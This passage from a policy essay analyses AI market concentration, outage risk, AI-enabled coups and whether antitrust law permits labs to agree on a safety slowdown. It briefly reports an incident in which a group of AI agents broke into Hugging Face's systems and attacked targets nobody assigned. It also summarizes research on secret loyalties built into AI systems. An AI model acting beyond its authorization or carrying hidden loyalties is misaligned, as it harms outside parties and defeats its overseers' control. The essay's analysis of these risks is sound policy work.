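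Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared hiring algorithm can harm employers too. In their model, two firms competing for the same applicants may hire worse people overall if both use the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than either firm's own judgment. Each firm still has a reason to use it. Customers can therefore create a monoculture in a market with many AI providers by all choosing the best one.

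Having several providers doesn't guarantee independent mistakes either. Connor Toups and colleagues studied commercial AI systems in 2023 and found that some people got wrong results from every system available. Improvements to individual systems rarely helped them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company made especially similar mistakes, but so did the most accurate models from different companies. A merger would therefore reduce diversity less than one would expect from the number of firms.

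*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending each question to whichever of thousands of models suits it best. Many of the researchers work for Martian, a company that develops such routing. The paper cites a theorem that a large group of fairly reliable judges will almost always reach the right answer. The theorem assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which Kim's results contradict. If most businesses used the same router, it would become another component they share.

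### What outages have cost

Cloud outages are the clearest evidence that a fault in one shared component can disrupt many companies at once. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia disrupted services for nearly 15 hours. The monitoring site Downdetector received more than 17 million reports, covering over 3,500 companies. A month later, an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites. ChatGPT and Claude, which belong to rival companies, both became unavailable to many users.

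The cost of a failure can be far out of proportion to the share of computers affected. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies had direct losses of $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of them.

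Damage often grows faster than the number of users hit, because fewer working systems remain to take over. Suppose it grows with the square of the share of users hit. With H as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index divided by 10,000 and p as each provider's chance of failure, expected damage is

p(1 − p) × H + p²

At p = 2 percent, expected damage is 0.02 for a monopolist and about 0.007 for three equal independent providers. When p is small, expected damage is almost proportional to the concentration index, so concentration matters much more here than for a failure that one small lab can cause.

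When a provider fails, the others also need enough spare capacity to serve its users. If one of three equal providers fails and its users split evenly between the other two, each has to handle 50 percent more work. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT went down, and so did Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity, possibly because ChatGPT's users had moved to them. Providers with little spare capacity can therefore fail together even if they share no equipment, but spare capacity is expensive.

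The labs share cloud providers more than they used to. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In November 2025, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, which also supplies Anthropic. OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft, but trouble at Amazon is more likely to affect both labs.

Financial regulators worry about the same dependence. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many banks to misjudge the same risks at once. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, pointed to banks' reliance on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models. In January 2026, a committee of British MPs called for stress tests based on AI failures and urged the government to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under direct supervision. No AI model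 had caused a banking crisis when these warnings were made.

A dominant provider has some reason to prevent outages, since it loses sales while its service is down, but it doesn't bear the losses of an airline's stranded passengers. It also has no reason to encourage customers to keep a rival's model as a backup, although that may be the cheapest protection. A regulator could require banks to keep such a backup and to check that it uses a different host.

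### Power over everyone else

Concentration can also harm outsiders by giving a company power over them. Under the share rule, a larger firm takes more care because it loses more when things go wrong. But when a firm uses its power to gain from what outsiders lose, a merger only increases its reward. Korinek and Vipra warn that if one company controlled AI able to do any mental work, its power would extend far beyond the economy into politics and society. They add that a lab with better internal models can use them to build the next generation faster, which may leave its rivals further and further behind.

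Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how such power could become absolute in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who seizes a country today needs soldiers and officials to obey, and many may refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. Leaders could openly build systems loyal to themselves, or someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that a government later buys. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or attack an opponent's computers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that labs share their capabilities with several independent groups, and that governments buy critical systems from more than one provider.

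If each of three military suppliers has a 2 percent chance of building a secret loyalty into its systems, buying from all three raises the chance of getting at least one disloyal system to 5.9 percent. The chance that at least two suppliers have done so is only 0.12 percent. Buying from several suppliers is therefore safer if a plotter needs most of the army's systems, but more dangerous if a third of them would be enough.

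The danger of a coup depends on AI replacing people whom a plotter now needs, and some researchers doubt that this will happen quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which leaves time to build safeguards. Yet they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because that would create single points of failure, which is a reason to prefer several providers even if one doesn't expect a coup.

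A more serious objection is that several companies may not check one another well. If one lab's lead keeps growing, nine weaker rivals may be unable to stop it. More labs also give more people the chance to try to gain such a lead, and give spies more places to steal a powerful model from. The companies may also all answer to the same government, and having more American labs would not by itself prevent US officials from shutting down models at all of them, as they did at Anthropic over the summer.

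## How rivals can limit harm by agreement without merging

AI providers could also agree to take more care without merging. Society would keep the price competition, backups and independent judgments that several providers offer, and might get some of the restraint of a single owner. In the example of four equal firms, a safety test costs 12 and prevents an accident that would do 20 of damage to the industry and 80 to everyone else. A firm deciding alone counts only its own share of the damage, 5, and skips the test. If all four agree to test their own models, each pays 12 and avoids 20 of damage, 5 from its own accident and 15 from its rivals' accidents.

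Each firm would gain even more by breaking the agreement while the others kept it, since it would save 12 and lose only 5. An agreement therefore works only if the firms can detect and punish cheating. Like a merged firm, the firms would also ignore the 80 in harm that falls on everyone else.

A cartel is also an agreement between rivals to hold something back, so competition law limits what AI providers can promise one another.

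### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output as illegal per se, or automatically illegal, because such agreements nearly always hurt customers. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

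Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their loss, so a lab has to worry about lawsuits from its customers as well as from the government.

Safety does not excuse a restraint under either test, as the Supreme Court made clear in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider this argument. Judges applying the rule of reason may ask whether an agreement helps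 or harms competition, but not whether competition itself is good for the public, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act.

The argument for slowing AI is similar, since it holds that competition leads labs to neglect safety. A court could therefore refuse to consider it, however strong the evidence. A lab would do better to argue that an agreement helps competition, for example because joint tests let customers compare models.

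Judges have good reason to be suspicious, because companies have used safety as an excuse for keeping rivals out. In 1980, members of a US fire safety association voted on whether its model building code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* that the steel conduit makers were not immune from antitrust law.

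### Carmakers that agreed to clean less

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing or fitting pollution controls. The companies shared their patents on these controls without charge, so none of them could profit much from inventing a better one. The government also accused them of agreeing on when to introduce new devices. In 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers had their own controls ready for the 1966 models. They settled the case later in 1969, so no court ruled on the charges. They did not admit guilt but promised not to restrain competition in this way.

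In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a similar agreement on diesel cars. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The cars used a urea solution to clean their exhaust by selective catalytic reduction, the same method as the expensive controls on American coal plants. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on the size of the tanks for this solution and on how much of it a car would use. They broke competition law by agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other joint work, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks.

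### Why a joint decision can reduce care

In *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?* (2017), the economists Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel explained how such agreements can backfire. In their model, customers will pay more for sustainable products. Firms first choose how sustainable to make their products, then set output or prices. If the firms coordinate on sustainability, they make their products less sustainable.

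A simple version has two firms with similar products. After production costs, each firm earns 10 + v − q − 0.5r per unit, where v is how sustainable its product is, q is its own output and r is its rival's output. Reaching sustainability v costs the firm v².

| What the firms decide together | Sustainability of each product | Output of each firm | Benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 5.1 | 38.8 |
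| Sustainability only | 1.9 | 4.8 | 34.0 |
| Output only | 3.3 | 4.4 | 29.6 |
| Both, as after a merger | 2.0 | 4.0 | 24.0 |

A firm that decides alone how much to spend on sustainability considers the customers a cleaner product would win from its rival. Firms that decide together gain nothing by moving customers from one to the other, so they spend less. Coordinating output leads them to spend more, because the higher profit on each sale makes customers more worth winning. Customers lose from coordinated output in this example, although Schinkel and Spiegel found that they can gain if the products are close substitutes and sustainability is cheap to improve.

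In the safety test example, agreement increased care because each firm's test also protected its rivals. Here, agreement reduces sustainability because a firm's cleaner product hurts its rival. Firms take these effects on each other into account only when they act together. AI labs might therefore agree to isolate their test agents more securely, since a break-in by one lab's agents can discredit them all. If they also agreed on how reliable their products should be, they would probably choose less reliability than competition would produce. Neither kind of agreement gives them a reason to prevent harm that affects only outsiders.

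An agreement can help outsiders if it sets a minimum standard that firms can exceed. In 2000, the European Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers with over 90 percent of the market to stop making or importing the least efficient machines. They could still compete on price and sell machines that used even less power. The Commission estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

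Regulators don't approve every such deal. In 2013, the Dutch competition authority objected when power companies planned to close five old coal plants together. It calculated that higher electricity prices would cost customers more than the cleaner air was worth. It didn't count lower carbon emissions as a benefit, because a European cap let other plants use the permits the closures would free up. The plants closed later because the government set efficiency requirements they couldn't meet.

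### Which kinds of pause are legal

Felstead applies antitrust law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), two AI governance researchers. Under their scheme, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops developing it. Other labs learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have found out what went wrong and taken precautions. The legal risk depends on how the labs commit themselves.

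| Form of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | The labs promise one another to pause | High, because a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each lab promises an auditor to pause if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, though independent, objective tests would help |
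| Law | The government orders the pause | None |

A promise in OpenAI's charter could move from the first row to the second. If a careful rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's consent, but it would need that consent to assist. Felstead thinks a court might see the result as an agreement to limit output.

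Labs can probably cooperate legally in most other ways, such as sharing accident reports. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They would learn more by testing unreleased models, but doing so might also reveal launch dates or commercial plans, which could weaken competition between them.

### The push for a joint slowdown in 2026

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, sought to use the annual defence bill to protect some cooperation between AI companies from antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law when the debate over slowing AI began that month.

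*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) started that debate with two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a large group of agents could attack targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that labs could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two and spent it on alignment.

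Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He accepted that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Within two days, Altman replied that OpenAI would go ahead without waiting for Congress or an antitrust waiver, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

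On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a California federal court. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies illegally agreed to coordinate a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. They rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses, and allege that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the deal in public. Stan noted that they don't claim the companies' safety concerns are fake, and under the *Professional Engineers* ruling they may not need to.

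The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Rivals don't break Section 1 merely because each slows down expecting the others to do the same. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more than Amodei's essay does, because it confirms that the companies were working together, though possibly on something other than speed. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. If courts accept that reasoning, a careful company will have less reason to ask publicly whether a safety agreement is legal.

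On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives from five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and from the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they hack other systems.
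- A separate internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

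The administration was less friendly to an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their business from competitors, according to the article. Law360 described the exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had spoken of a narrow waiver for certain safety talks. Such a waiver might let labs compare test results without letting them agree on how fast to develop.

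In November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Such a law would make an exemption for pacing unnecessary. But it was an early outline, and by then the leading labs had slowed down only through delays that each announced separately. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could cite those delays as evidence of a deal, although a delay that a company chooses on its own is legal.

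### What the White House Accord leaves out

The companies that signed the accord said nothing about how fast they would develop AI. The accord therefore does not slow the race in Gan's model of racing labs, because each lab can still choose how much computing power to use for capability research and gains as much as before from getting ahead.

Audits could still reduce the risk by making labs do more or better safety work, but racing labs respond by speeding up. For example, with audits that made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old speed. Because they would speed up, it would fall only to 66 percent, losing about a quarter of the benefit.

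A voluntary promise about speed would not solve the problem, because each lab would gain by breaking it, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

Gan's verdict concerns only the accord's effect on the race. The model leaves out smaller accidents, and the first layer of controls covers the kind of failure that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems. Better monitoring could prevent another break-in even if development continued at full speed. But the companies don't have to publish their audit results, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the controls work. The accord's text suggests that putting the four layers into law might eventually make sense. Gan notes that this would make them binding but would still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

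### Ways to permit or require a slowdown

An exemption passed by Congress would protect labs from private plaintiffs as well as from the government. A 2015 law already lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would do the same for dangers from frontier models. Felstead supports that approach for sharing information, but for pauses he suggests amending a 1993 law on joint research. Under that law, courts judge research ventures by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. It does not protect agreements that limit output, so Congress would have to add an exception for short, reviewable pauses that respond to a specific danger.

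An exemption would also make the agreement legal, so labs could enforce it. In the opening example, a firm gains 7 by skipping the test while the others run it. If the firms could sign a binding contract with a penalty above 7, none would cheat. But they would still ignore harm to outsiders when choosing the terms, and labs that refused to sign could carry on at full speed. A US exemption would not protect the signatories from European competition law.

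For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum about AI safety agreements. Hardly any wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Others feared that a fixed rule would soon be out of date. Hanley and Rao went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

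Most of the Chamber's experts thought existing law could handle legitimate cooperation but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. A lab can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, reply that it will sue, or decline to state its intentions. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions and does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, so it would not have prevented the *Buist* case.

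Guidance would help most with joint tests and accident reports. It is less suitable for an agreement to slow down, because the agencies can't make an illegal agreement legal. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that the agencies may weigh safety against competition at all after *Professional Engineers*.

Another difficulty is that a slowdown works best if every competitor joins, while regulators are most comfortable with agreements that leave out plenty of them. The guidelines withdrawn in 2024 generally protected partners with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent, or joint research that left at least three independent rivals doing similar work. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 57 percent of business use in Menlo's 2025 survey. They might still have passed the research test if enough other labs stayed out of the agreement, but those labs could then have kept racing.

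Officials could also run the talks themselves, setting the agenda, keeping records, and stopping any discussion of prices or customers. Hanley and Rao propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington shows what they consider real leadership. Felstead mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies when the agreements help national defence. Companies in such an agreement may have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But official supervision protects the public only if the officials want the labs to be careful, and Trump has said AI companies should police themselves.

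A law that applies to every lab avoids the antitrust problem, because a lab that pauses under a legal order has not made an agreement with its rivals. The law also binds labs that would never sign a contract, and lawmakers can count harm to outsiders when they decide how strict to make it. Companies can campaign for such a law together. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled in *Noerr* that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by jointly lobbying for laws that hurt truckers.

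Regulatory capture is one danger of such a law. Lawmakers would also need a limit that inspectors can measure. A lab could evade a cap on the share of computing used for capability research by relabeling some of that research as safety work or customer service. The law would not reach foreign labs unless their governments adopted similar rules. The United States has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, Amodei notes, but a hotline does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

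A law is still a much better way to slow development than an antitrust exemption, because it can bind every domestic lab and lawmakers can consider people who own no shares in one. Guidance from the antitrust agencies is enough for most joint tests and accident reports, and they could issue it without Congress. If lawsuits like *Buist* discouraged labs from warning one another about dangerous models, an exemption for sharing that information would be a reasonable addition.

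### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

Labs can profit from agreeing to slow down even if the danger is imaginary. Suppose three labs each earn 20 from their current models and could each spend 10 on a better one. If all three spend the money, they keep the same customers at the same prices, and each earns 10. If they agree to wait, each earns 20, and customers go without the better models. Labs could therefore make the same agreement out of sincere concern or greed, so a court or regulator has to look at its terms.

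| Agreement | What the firms limited | Could a firm still do more for outsiders? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US carmakers (alleged) | Pollution controls | No | They settled and promised to stop |
| German carmakers | Exhaust cleaning beyond the legal minimum | No | The Commission imposed fines |
| European washing machine makers | Sales of the least efficient machines | Yes | The Commission approved it |
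| Dutch power companies | Output from old coal plants | Yes | The authority objected |
| A joint AI slowdown | Capability research | Yes | Undecided |

The carmakers limited the precaution, while a joint AI slowdown would limit the activity that creates the danger. Each lab could still spend more on safety than the others. But the Dutch case shows that this isn't enough. Customers would lose some of the benefits of better models, and outsiders would gain little in return if foreign labs or open-weight models soon supplied the same capabilities.

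The agreement should therefore apply only to research that outside experts consider dangerous, and it should end when they find that the labs have dealt with the danger. The experts would be harder to influence if the labs neither chose nor paid them. Labs far behind the frontier should be free to catch up, since a rule that stopped every lab from advancing would protect the leaders. The labs should also keep competing on price, reliability and service.

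Prices during a slowdown would help regulators distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. Gan points out that a limit on research frees computing that labs can use to serve customers. The price of using existing models should therefore fall, or at least stay level, unless demand or the labs' costs rise sharply. If the labs slowed their research, left the spare computing idle and charged more, regulators would have good reason to suspect a cartel.
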